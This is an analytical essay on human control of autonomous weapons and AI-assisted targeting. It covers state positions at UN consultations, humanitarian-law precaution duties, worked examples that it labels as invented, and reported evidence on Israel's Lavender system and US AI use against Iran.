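The standard may also change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. Senator Ruben Gallego objected that a rushed revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and his office's statement quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In late July, before the update had appeared, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The senator's concern about testing is the more serious one for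 this position, because a government that relies on control before launch has fewer other safeguards if it cuts the work that comes before launch.

### The Chair's question

In the online consultation of 28 May 2025, the Chair of the expert group asked delegations whether compliance with IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. Varella records that Australia, Brazil, France, Germany and others answered no.

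Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before selection and engagement. Australia said the law would not necessarily require control at the moment of selection and engagement, and that the right level of control depended on the weapon and the context. France placed control in the system's development and programming and in the framework for each mission, which would set rules of engagement and limit the weapon in time, space and objectives. It also said that an operator must be able to monitor the system's reliability during deployment, and that some situations call for more direct control, such as a way to deactivate the system where feasible. Russia listed similar tools, including testing, timely intervention, and limits on target types, duration, area and scale of use, but it wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

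These answers agree on timing but on little else. Taken literally, the French condition on monitoring would rule out a munition that loses contact with its operator at launch, which Germany's answer seems to allow. Russia's list resembles what a disarmament campaign might propose, but if every state may choose from it freely, no state can break the rule. Russia accepted the stage-neutral view of timing but declined hard limits, though a treaty could include both.

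Austria thought people must have control both when developing a weapon and when it engages a target. It also disputed the assumption that "indirect" control means early control, arguing that indirect control can continue during an engagement and differs from direct control in quality, not timing. Human Rights Watch complained that nobody had defined "direct" and "indirect" well enough to answer the question.

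Delegations also used "control" to mean different things. For Australia, control measures are whatever determines a weapon's effects, including design, testing and the parameters for a mission, whereas judgement is a commander's decision to use a particular weapon in a particular operation. South Africa used "control" for the direct operation of the weapon, with human oversight throughout the targeting process, and "judgement" for the higher-level decision about when and how to use it. That people can exercise control before launch is almost trivially true in Australia's sense of the word but nearly a contradiction in South Africa's.

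### When does the law require the judgement?

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol places its main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They often work in a headquarters, hours before the strike. The proportionality rule requires them to weigh expected harm against anticipated advantage, both of which are forecasts. These duties do not require a person to look at the target in the last second. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Law of War Manual states the proportionality rule in similar terms.

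American diplomats built on this at the May meeting, saying that control over a weapon is only one way to comply with the law. Australia agreed that neither treaties nor custom contains a separate duty of human control. The United Kingdom conceded that the law does not state such a duty, but thought that people could not comply in practice unless they could make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects.

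In most cases, it hardly matters whether human control is a separate duty or only a means to an end. A commander who launches a munition with no limit on its search area has probably failed to take feasible precautions either way. The distinction would matter if a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians far more reliably than any person. Such a weapon could one day replace human control if control is only a means, but the commander would still have to exercise control if it is a duty in its own right. Austria and Mexico argued that the technology raises new problems and that states may write new rules for it. That is a sound reason for creating the duty, but it also suggests that the duty does not exist yet.

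Human Rights Watch based a different argument on existing law. Whoever uses the weapon has to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive in a complex and rapidly changing environment, so people must exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". This appears to refute the stage-neutral position only if the attack starts after the launch. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary and does not specify how long one lasts. If an attack begins when the munition leaves its tube, a judgement at launch is made at the time of attack, but if the attack is only the munition's dive, nobody makes the judgement at that time.

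A sensible reading is that one judgement made before launch can cover an attack, but only while the facts behind it still roughly describe the area. Defining an attack much more broadly or narrowly causes problems. If a munition's week-long patrol over a province counts as one attack, a commander could weigh the total advantage of thirty strikes against their total harm, which would hide one indefensible strike. If every projectile is a separate attack, ordinary barrages become hard to justify, because no officer weighs each shell.

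Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty is hard to apply to a munition with no link to an operator, because nothing becomes apparent to anyone after launch. A defender of such weapons can reply that the same is true of a shell, but a shell is in flight for only a minute or so. A commander who chooses a weapon that flies unwatched for three hours has chosen not to find out. The duty to take precautions in the choice of weapon probably covers this. If the army had a version with a working data link and could feasibly have used it, the commander needs a reason for not using it.

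The ICRC takes a position between Human Rights Watch and the United States. It told the May meeting that people need not have direct physical control of a weapon at all times, but must keep control over its effects through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions. So the ICRC accepts early control if binding rules limit what the weapon can do afterwards. But it has at times questioned, in a passage DiNapoli quotes, whether control during development and deployment can make up for minimal or no control while the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. The answer must depend on how strict the limits are, and simple arithmetic gives some idea of that.

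### Limits on area, time, target and number

The example below is invented, and so are its figures. An army wants to destroy rocket launchers that the enemy has mounted on lorries. Its munition searches for them without supervision, and some civilian lorries look enough like launchers to fool it. Planners can estimate the harm from mistaken identity by multiplying three numbers:

expected wrongful strikes = look-alikes per km² × area searched in km² × chance of error per look-alike

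Suppose the countryside contains 0.2 look-alikes per km², and the munition searches 50 km² and wrongly attacks 2% of the look-alikes it meets. On average, it will make 0.2 × 50 × 0.02 = 0.2 wrongful strikes per launch, or one in every five launches. If the planners confine the search to 5 km², the average falls to 0.02, or one in every fifty launches, without any change to the weapon or anyone watching it.

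A convoy of nineteen civilian lorries then drives into the box, raising the number of look-alikes from one to twenty. The density is now 4 look-alikes per km², and the expected number of wrongful strikes is 0.4.

| Situation | Look-alikes in the area | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km², quiet roads | 10 | 0.2 |
| 5 km², quiet roads | 1 | 0.02 |
| 5 km², convoy inside | 20 | 0.4 |
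| 50 km², same convoy inside | 29 | 0.58 |

The convoy raises the risk in the small box to twenty times what the commander believed it was when ordering the launch, and to twice the risk in the large area without the convoy. In the large area, the same convoy only about triples the risk. Tight limits lower the risk but make the estimate more sensitive to a single surprise. However, a passing convoy is less likely to enter a small box than a large one.

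Even two more lorries could overturn the judgement. Suppose the commander would accept no more than 0.05 expected wrongful strikes. At an error rate of 2%, that allows 2.5 look-alikes. The box already contains one, so two more would bring the figure to 0.06, and the launch should not have gone ahead. If a drone has just shown that no other lorries are within 10 km of the box, the commander's judgement holds for about fifteen minutes, the time a lorry takes to cover that distance at 40 km/h. To approve a two-hour search to the same standard, the staff would need to account for every lorry within 80 km.

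A limit on duration can therefore be based on how long the judgement stays valid, which is roughly the distance the staff have checked divided by the speed of whatever might arrive. On land, with ordinary traffic, that is often minutes, so Human Rights Watch seems right that control "long before" an attack is weak there. The judgement would stay valid for longer where look-alikes are rare and slow.

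If a limit on target type restricts the profile to lorries with raised launch tubes, fewer civilian vehicles resemble it and the munition mistakes a smaller share of those for targets. A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage but does not make a mistake less likely. With twenty look-alikes and a 2% error rate, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A munition with a single warhead would therefore make about 0.33 wrongful strikes on average, only slightly fewer than the 0.4 expected without a cap. With 200 look-alikes, a weapon that could strike repeatedly would make four wrongful strikes on average, while a single warhead could make at most one.

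The formula makes the planners' task look easier than it is. It assumes that they know the error rate, but a figure from a test range may not hold in rain or against an enemy who disguises launchers as delivery lorries. The calculation for the single warhead also treats errors as independent. Lorries in a convoy are often the same model, so a munition that misidentifies one may well misidentify them all. Finally, the formula counts only strikes on the wrong object, which leaves out people standing beside a real launcher. The commander must also consider them before launch, and they can arrive as quickly as the lorries.

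### Controlling the system instead of the loop

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a human is in the loop, partly because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. It is just as unclear whether a fighter pilot who "calls plays" for several unmanned aircraft is in their loop. He also makes the familiar complaint that the label does not measure how much attention the human is paying.

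He also thinks that focusing on the loop draws attention away from designers. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Although there were people in every loop on the bridge, part of the fault lay with the engineers who had designed the steering system long before the collision.

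In place of the loop, DiNapoli proposes that control of a system is generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can have this ability as designers and testers, operators, or supervisors, and less involvement in one role calls for more in another. He compares this to a father walking with two four-year-olds, his own and a neighbour's. At the road, the father trusts his own child to stop because he has spent years teaching the child, but he gets ready to grab the other child's hand.

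DiNapoli's definition of meaningful human control does not require that anyone be able to stop an attack. Three of the four earlier definitions he compares include some power to intervene, but he rejects this requirement as too narrow and at odds with how states already use their defensive systems. He would also apply his standard far beyond weapons. In 2020 the US Army tested three programs together: one gathered intelligence, another turned it into target coordinates, and the last paired the targets with weapons. Directive 3000.09 covers none of them, because none is a weapon system. DiNapoli therefore does not tie human control to a particular stage, but he rejects the view that it should apply only to the strike.

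The difficulty is how much one of his roles must make up for another. In the lorry example, better design does make up for worse knowledge of the road, because the risk depends on how often the munition mistakes a lorry for a launcher, multiplied by the number of lorries. But after the convoy arrives, the designers would have to cut that error rate from 2% to 0.1% to bring the risk back to what the commander approved. Testing can measure the error rate, but it can't predict how many lorries will come down the road.

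One of DiNapoli's own examples makes the difficulty worse. An armed drone follows a group of fighters through a city towards a known command post. It waits until they leave a crowded street and then fires, killing several civilians, although none would have died if it had waited one more block. DiNapoli considers the strike lawful (which is doubtful if waiting had no disadvantage) and uses it to show why war needs human beings. But if engineers had tested the drone thoroughly and a commander had set its mission with care, they could have understood and shaped its outcomes, and the drone would have been under meaningful human control by his definition. If anything was still missing, it was a person's judgement at the moment of firing, which the definition does not require.

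His standard also divides responsibility among commanders, designers and trainers. He imagines a drone ordered to attack a man in a blue hat, which kills a civilian instead. If too many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander is mainly at fault. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the fault may lie with the designers. If it could never tell the two colors apart and nobody told the commander, the fault may lie with whoever trained the operators. The reasoning is fair, but it helps the victim's family only if the army has records that show which of these happened, and DiNapoli concedes that responsibility may be hard to determine in practice.

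### Weapons that nobody supervises

Some writers go further and defend weapons that have no human involvement after activation. DiNapoli quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox on C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds and can run without an operator's approval. Cox argues that its software applies the judgement of engineers who studied what such threats look like, so people make the targeting decision and the machine carries it out later. The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon are also broader than many critics assume, so a general demand for a human in or on the loop would apply to systems that few people object to.

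This defence is persuasive for C-RAM, because an object on a mortar's trajectory towards a base is nearly always a mortar round, and that will still be true months after the engineers write the code. The objection is that the engineers chose only a general rule, which the gun then applies to a particular object. This matters little when the rule nearly always fits. In 2003, Patriot batteries also applied general rules, but friendly aircraft were in the same airspace as enemy missiles, and the batteries shot some of them down. The problem is worse for a munition that searches for lorries, because whether it should attack depends on facts about a particular road on a particular afternoon that no engineer could have known.

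Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher, offers a way to bring such facts into the earlier decision. Her *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) borrows from medicine, where patients write advance care directives stating which treatments they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Commanders would deliberate ahead of time and record in an "advance control directive" what they authorise a weapon to do in future circumstances. Devitt intends this for operations that move too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive throughout. The record would also show who authorised what, which is badly needed in DiNapoli's blue-hat case.

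The medical comparison is weaker than it looks. A patient's directive governs what happens to the patient, who has consented to it, whereas a commander's governs what happens to strangers. More importantly, when circumstances differ from those a patient foresaw, a doctor or relative at the bedside can work out what the patient would have wanted. A munition over a road has no one to do this, so it can follow only the conditions that people anticipated and that its sensors can detect.

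Still, a directive of this kind could specify when it lapses. For the lorry hunt, it might forbid any attack once the munition's camera counts more than two look-alikes in the box, or after fifteen minutes, whichever comes first. The weapon could then check at least part of the commander's forecast, but not where the forecast came from. Someone told the commander that the countryside held 0.2 look-alikes per km² and that the roads were clear, and in a modern headquarters that person may have read this information off a screen.

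## Should people take part in every stage, from sensing to strike?

Supporters of the whole-cycle position want people involved at every stage because they worry about how the information on a commander's screen got there. Before a commander considers an attack, other people and programs have chosen where to point the sensors, which signals to keep, how to interpret them and which possible targets deserve attention. Someone involved only in the last step relies on these choices but can seldom see them.

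### How early choices settle later ones

*The human element in decisions about the use of force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, depicts the military decision process as an iceberg with the weapon as its visible tip. Below the waterline, political leaders decide to intervene, strategic commanders turn the political aim into military objectives, operational commanders turn those objectives into tasks, and tactical commanders direct the units that carry them out. People therefore make critical decisions long before anyone deploys a weapon.

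Hardly anyone disputes this about human staffs. It is harder to say how much a machine's work at an early stage can determine, but an example with invented figures gives some idea. Suppose 100,000 adults live in a district and 1,000 of them are fighters. A program scores everyone's phone records by how closely they resemble those of known fighters, and lists as a possible target anyone who scores above a cut-off, which somebody has to choose.

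| Cut-off | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 (50% of fighters) | 99 (0.1% of civilians) | 17% |
| Loose | 800 (80% of fighters) | 1,980 (2% of civilians) | 71% |

An officer then reviews the names one at a time. With the loose list, the officer would have to catch 95% of the mistakes to bring the number of civilians down to 99, which is no better than approving the whole strict list without reading it. Whoever set the cut-off, perhaps an engineer months earlier, had more influence over how many civilians were in danger than most reviewers could have. The officer may never learn this, because a file on one person contains nothing about the list as a whole.

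According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), commanders who cannot see how unreliable a machine's inferences are end up making legal judgements based on a picture of events that they cannot check. Blanchard and Bruun add that even a decision-support system that works exactly as intended may leave out something the commander needed to know, because designers build these systems to simplify the battlefield by filtering out noise.

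The example supports only part of the whole-cycle position, though. It is a good reason for a responsible person to choose the cut-off and know its consequences, but they can do that once for the whole list, before the operation. The example doesn't show that anyone must monitor the program as it scores each phone.

### From attacks to target lists

Roff and Moyes (2016) made an early version of the argument in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at the CCW. They began with the premise that a machine should not apply force without any human control. They added that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. Control therefore requires the user to understand the intended outcome, the technology and the place where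 it will operate. Much of that knowledge comes from other people and systems, and Roff and Moyes warned that over-confidence in those systems can bias the user's judgement.

Roff and Moyes attached the firmest duty to the attack itself. They argued that a person must apply legal judgement to each attack at the tactical level, and that orders from a higher headquarters could not replace that judgement. A weapon could not move from one attack to the next unless a person ordered it to. They also wanted people to build control into design and training before a war, and to hold someone accountable afterwards. They observed that commanders' choices of where and when to attack come out of wider information gathering. This is the main reason for requiring people to take part in every stage, but Roff and Moyes did not propose that rule or demand any particular human role in information gathering.

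Ten years later, Moyes went further. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states, on behalf of Article 36, to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for recommending targets until international rules exist. Under the rules they want, such systems could not be "the primary basis for life and death decisions", people could refuse to let the systems use their personal data, and states would have to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. Guyot and Moyes think these systems, like autonomous weapons, threaten a body of law that relies on people making morally engaged decisions.

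In a June 2026 briefing for informal UN talks on military AI, Human Rights Watch joined the Stop Killer Robots coalition in calling for a moratorium, to start at once, under which armed forces could not make any AI system the basis for a decision about what or whom to target. It would apply to generative AI too. Before lifting the moratorium, states would have to keep all systems used in military operations under meaningful human control and ensure that they operate at a speed and scale within their users' cognitive capacities. The briefing leaves out autonomous weapons because Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty on them.

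Small differences in wording affect what each proposal would prohibit. In the valley example, a program proposes three likely radar sites. Article 36's halt would stop an army from using that program at all. Human Rights Watch's moratorium might not apply if an analyst confirmed a site from fresh photographs, since the program would then arguably not be *the* basis for the decision. Article 36's permanent rules would probably allow this too. So neither group is asking people to do all the sensing and analysis themselves.

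### The decision cycle and the life cycle

People who call for human involvement "at every stage" often confuse the stages of an attack with the stages of a system's life. The decision cycle repeats with each attack. The life cycle runs from a system's design through testing, purchase, training and use to its retirement. In the phone example, checking one name is part of the decision cycle, and measuring how many civilians each cut-off would catch is part of the life cycle.

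The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit developed by University of Southern Denmark researchers with 49 specialists, divides the life cycle into nine stages. Only two, operational command and tactical employment, cover the planning and conduct of particular attacks. An army could therefore truthfully report human involvement in seven of the nine stages even if nobody had checked a single target. An officer could also review every name on a target list produced by a program nobody had tested.

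The table sorts the main demands by cycle. The governments' positions come from Varella's account of the May 2025 consultation on autonomous weapons.

| Who | In each attack | Over the system's life |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Human oversight throughout the targeting process | Not addressed |
| Austria | Control during engagement | Control during development |
| United Kingdom | Control of the weapon's effects in use | Human intervention across the life cycle |
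| France | Mission limits and monitoring, with direct control in some situations | Control in development and programming |
| Roff and Moyes | Human legal judgement on every attack | Design, training and accountability |
| Guyot and Moyes | AI never the primary basis for a decision to kill | Disclosure of functions and harms |
| Human Rights Watch | Informed deliberation, at a pace people can manage | Testing, traceability and lawfully gathered data |

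Of these governments, South Africa comes closest to the whole-cycle position. It separated responsibility for engaging a target from responsibility for authorising the weapon's use, and wanted states to spell out both. But its statement was about autonomous weapons, so it does not show that South Africa would want the same oversight of intelligence software. Austria's requirements cover the weapon's development, early in its life cycle, and the engagement, at the end of the decision cycle, so they would not apply to a program that puts names on a list.

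Ingvild Bode, who leads the AutoPractices Project, warns that involving more people at more stages does not necessarily mean more control. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) examined air-defence systems, loitering munitions and decision-support systems, and found that a person in the loop can still have weak control. People and decision-support systems share the work of thinking and influence each other, so each extra point of contact is also a point where software can shape someone's judgement. Bode would have armies specify each person's job, such as correcting the system, stopping it in an emergency or deliberately slowing a decision, and assign these jobs across the system's whole life cycle.

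The two cycles merge when software keeps learning in the field. The toolkit describes "tiny AI lifecycles" at the point of use, in which a system gathers new data and its underlying models train on them. Earlier test results may then no longer apply to the software in use, so someone has to repeat the evaluation during the campaign.

### What taking part would involve

At the sensing stage, taking part means being able to trace the data. The AutoPractices Project asks developers to record where training data came from, what is missing from them and whether an enemy could have tampered with them. Suppose a program marks a building as an ammunition store because of the lorries that visit it. If its training data on ammunition lorries came mainly from one region, nobody should assume that it can recognise such lorries in another, where civilian businesses such as bakeries may use the same type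 of lorry. Human Rights Watch would also exclude data gathered in violation of human rights.

An analyst must then be able to contest the machine's interpretation, which requires seeing the data points behind the label, or what one contributor to the toolkit calls "the digital signature that creates a target". The toolkit favours screens that offer several courses of action over those that nudge the user towards one, but acknowledges that too much information can overwhelm people. At the May 2025 meeting, Mexico wanted users to be able to influence a weapon when they recognised a bias or an unexpected assessment of the target. An objection must also have an effect, so a building should not stay on the target list while an analyst's query about it waits for an answer.

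Someone should check the target independently before anyone approves the strike. The toolkit suggests comparing the output with other intelligence and having several operators review it. The reviewers' independence matters more than how many there are. If each reviewer of the loose phone list catches half the mistakes, five reviewers with separate sources would leave about 62 of the 1,980 civilians on the list, while five who read the same file and overlook the same things would leave 990.

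Finally, people need the authority to refuse. The toolkit's measures include ways to slow a system down, override it or switch it off, and "tactical patience", or accepting a slower tempo. This authority means little if officers must justify refusing a target but not approving one. After the strike, a record of the process, similar to an airliner's flight recorder, would let investigators see what each person knew. People must also check the damage assessment, because a program that wrongly reports the building as still standing may put it back on the target list.

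### Nuclear command as a test

The United States has accepted something close to the whole-cycle position for nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it included "informing," the rule covered the warnings and analysis a President would rely on before giving an order, which a strike-only rule would not have covered.

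A President who hears that missiles are on their way has minutes to respond and cannot personally check the radar. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Petrov interpreted the signal but did not control any missiles, so a rule requiring human control over only the final order would not have required a person in his post.

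However, the clause applied only to *critical* actions, not to every stage, so software could presumably still merge satellite and radar data if a person judged what the result meant. Officials also had to decide which actions counted as critical.

It is unclear whether the nuclear clause is still in force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that revoked "certain restrictions" of the Biden administration, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, but that description is too vague to show whether the clause was one of them. The memorandum generally favours faster adoption of AI, as ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported. It also bars companies from disabling AI models that the government has deployed, according to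 *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). This removes one possible safeguard in the life cycle, a supplier's power to withdraw a faulty model, though few officers would want a company to hold that power during a war.

Even if the clause survives, it only partly supports the same rule in conventional war. The nuclear case shows that a major military power can accept human involvement well before the order when a single mistake would be intolerable. But a decision to use nuclear weapons may never come, so a government can put people at every critical step. In an air campaign, staffs may have to consider hundreds of targets a day, and the nuclear case is not evidence that armies could involve people to the same extent in every strike.

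### Where states could write such a rule

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for where states could negotiate rules on decision-support systems. The first is to add these systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have a decade's experience of how people interact with automated targeting, and much of it would carry over. But those talks have mostly treated all technologies alike, so they might neglect problems peculiar to AI. States would also have to choose between covering only the few systems that most resemble weapons, which would omit most of the decision cycle, and covering so many that the discussion became superficial.

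Alternatively, states could open a separate process for decision support. It could borrow from the governance of AI in healthcare and law enforcement and address surveillance and human rights, which the talks on autonomous weapons have largely left aside. It would need time, money and new expertise. The two sets of rules might also contradict each other, because both could apply to the same equipment. A Patriot battery might come under one set in manual mode and the other in auto-fire mode.

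The remaining option is to rely only on general commitments about military AI. This is flexible, but such commitments would probably be too vague to help a staff officer decide how to check a target list.

Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three options, and they recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process. A separate process looks like the best choice for supporters of the whole-cycle position. States in the existing talks could not agree even to negotiate a ban on weapons that strike without human approval, so they are unlikely to agree on rules for software that does require it. Guyot and Moyes similarly want a treaty on autonomous weapons through the CCW and separate attention to AI-driven targeting. Drafters could limit contradictions between the two texts by using the same definition of target nomination in both.

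Existing law may offer a partial remedy. The First Additional Protocol requires legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but states have not settled whether this requirement covers decision-support systems. The ICRC argues that it does if the software is part of a weapons platform or influences how forces use their weapons. If governments agreed, lawyers would examine a targeting program before any unit relied on it. This would involve people in the program's life cycle, but someone would still have to check each target.

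### Speed, volume and breadth

Commanders' most obvious complaint is that people are slow. In 2025 the British Army tested a prototype targeting system, ASGARD, during a NATO exercise in Estonia, and its backers said it could shorten the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. If a person had to clear every stage, much of that gain would disappear. Human Rights Watch replies that the law requires all feasible precautions, and that an army cannot use time pressure it created as an excuse to skip them.

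This reply is convincing when the attacker sets the pace, as with an ammunition store that will still be there tomorrow, but weaker when the enemy does, as with a mobile launcher about to fire. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish between deliberate targeting, which leaves time for rigorous analysis, and dynamic targeting, which goes through largely the same steps in less time. They leave self-defence out of their scheme. But much of the early human involvement takes no time in battle, because a staff can examine training data and choose cut-offs weeks before the fighting.

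The volume of data is a harder problem. As Blanchard and Bruun explain, armies want decision-support systems partly because their sensors collect more than analysts can make sense of. Without software, analysts would leave most of the footage unwatched, including perhaps the few minutes that show children entering a house. But people can supervise a filter without watching everything it discards. If analysts draw 300 discarded clips at random and find no missed civilians, they can be about 95% confident that the program has missed civilians in fewer than 1% of all discarded clips. (At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) However, this rate is an average, and it could be higher for the street a commander is about to bomb. Human Rights Watch would instead limit the speed and scale of these systems to what their users can follow. That means fewer targets,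 which many commanders would not accept.

Some commentators also hope that decision-support systems will protect civilians, for example by mapping critical infrastructure before an attack. Guyot and Moyes answer that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm that civilians have suffered. The halt they propose covers systems that generate or recommend targets, so an army may be able to comply and still keep a program that only marks hospitals and waterworks to avoid.

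The most damaging objection to the position, as its supporters usually state it, is that it is too broad. Weather forecasts, fuel stocks and maintenance schedules all inform attacks, and no treaty could sensibly require meaningful human participation in each. Human Rights Watch itself says that different military uses of AI need different responses, and its briefing focuses on those that support decisions to use force. Guyot and Moyes consider only systems that propose targets. These limits make a rule workable, but accepting them means giving up the claim that people must take part in *every* stage. The remaining practical demand is for human control over how targets are generated as well as over the strike.

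Spreading control over more people can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Blanchard and Bruun describe this "many hands problem" for autonomous weapons, and a target list that passes through six offices has the same problem. South Africa's proposal to spell out separate responsibilities would help, provided each signature covered something specific, such as the source of the data or the choice of cut-off.

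Outsiders would struggle to verify any of this, because armies classify their target files, but a country's own investigators and courts could use the logs. If reviewers had approved all 2,780 names on the loose phone list, the logs would show it, and nobody could reasonably call that a review. A log is much less useful for a single name, because it can show that an officer opened a file for forty seconds and then approved it, but not whether the officer considered refusing.

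## Does a person who approves a machine's target still decide?

An officer who approves a machine's target has made a decision only if he or she would have rejected a bad one. A single approval cannot show this, but an army could test it over a few hundred approvals by adding names it knows to be wrong to the list and counting how many its reviewers refuse. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published such a count, so the evidence consists of soldiers' accounts, official statements and laboratory experiments.

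### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army reportedly used a program called Lavender to estimate who in Gaza belonged to an armed group. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) made the name public, drawing on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a program that learned the characteristics of known militants, searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for those characteristics, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, recommends building such a "target machine". Its examples of what could raise a score include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

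Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation by one of the unit's officers and concluded that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". In the training data, some people are labeled as militants and everyone else is unlabeled. This makes mistakes hard to measure, because an unlabeled person with a high score may be an undiscovered militant or a civilian who resembles one, and someone has to investigate the individual case to find out which.

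The six officers said that people who approved the machine's targets seldom made the decision themselves. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. Four of the six said that the program had marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that this was the peak and that the number depended on the score required for a match. On days when targets ran short, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

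B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm from a voice recording that the target was a man. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, apart from being a stamp of approval. A check on expected civilian deaths came next, but two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed a fixed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. One officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds each, compared with 4,625 shifts at an hour each.

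Officers then entered names from the list into "Where's Daddy?", the phone-tracking alert system. When one of those people reached the family home, an officer marked it for bombing. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. B. thought the most common error arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The 20-second check could not catch that mistake, since the new owner was usually a man too.

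### How good the evidence from Gaza is

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, the army said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The army also said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

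That last claim is hard to believe. In the 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in 2021. The army also acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article on the Lavender story in the AI Incident Database. The claim about independent examination is harder to assess. A rule requiring a proper check may well have existed while B. was spending 20 seconds on each name, because the army was describing its directives and the officers were describing what happened on their shifts.

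The officers' testimony also has weaknesses. The Guardian's parallel report does not corroborate it, because +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). Some details are inconsistent. +972 dates the blanket approval to about two weeks into the war, yet one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but it confirmed no other technical details and could not document when or where the army used any of these tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, holds that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

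The claim that a scoring tool exists is well supported, and the claim that human review was cursory is credible, partly because several officers described their own conduct unfavorably. The evidence for the exact numbers is weaker. The 20-second figure is one man's estimate of how long he usually spent on a review, and the error rate comes from an internal test that no outsider has seen.

Even if the test was sound, 10% probably understates the share of unlawful targets. Staff checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but Hamas also ran Gaza's police and civil defence, and being affiliated with those services does not make someone a lawful target. When officers lowered the threshold, they also added people who resembled known militants less closely than those in the sample presumably had. The sample of 300 was large enough, since chance alone would move a 90% result by only three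 or four points either way. A tenth of 37,000 is 3,700 people, and the Lieber Institute also reckons the program may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in a video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, but he did not name them (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said. At a Pentagon briefing in April he repeated that "humans are always in the loop" (The Morung Express, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*).

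Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference held by the software company Palantir that its Maven Smart System fuses sensor data into one picture, finds the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes munitions and a line of attack. Commanders can go from identifying a target to "actioning" it within one system (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to press reports, Maven ran with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and together they could rank targets by importance and draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. Cooper's and Stanley's statements are compatible, because a person may make every final decision after software has chosen the candidate targets, their order and the weapon.

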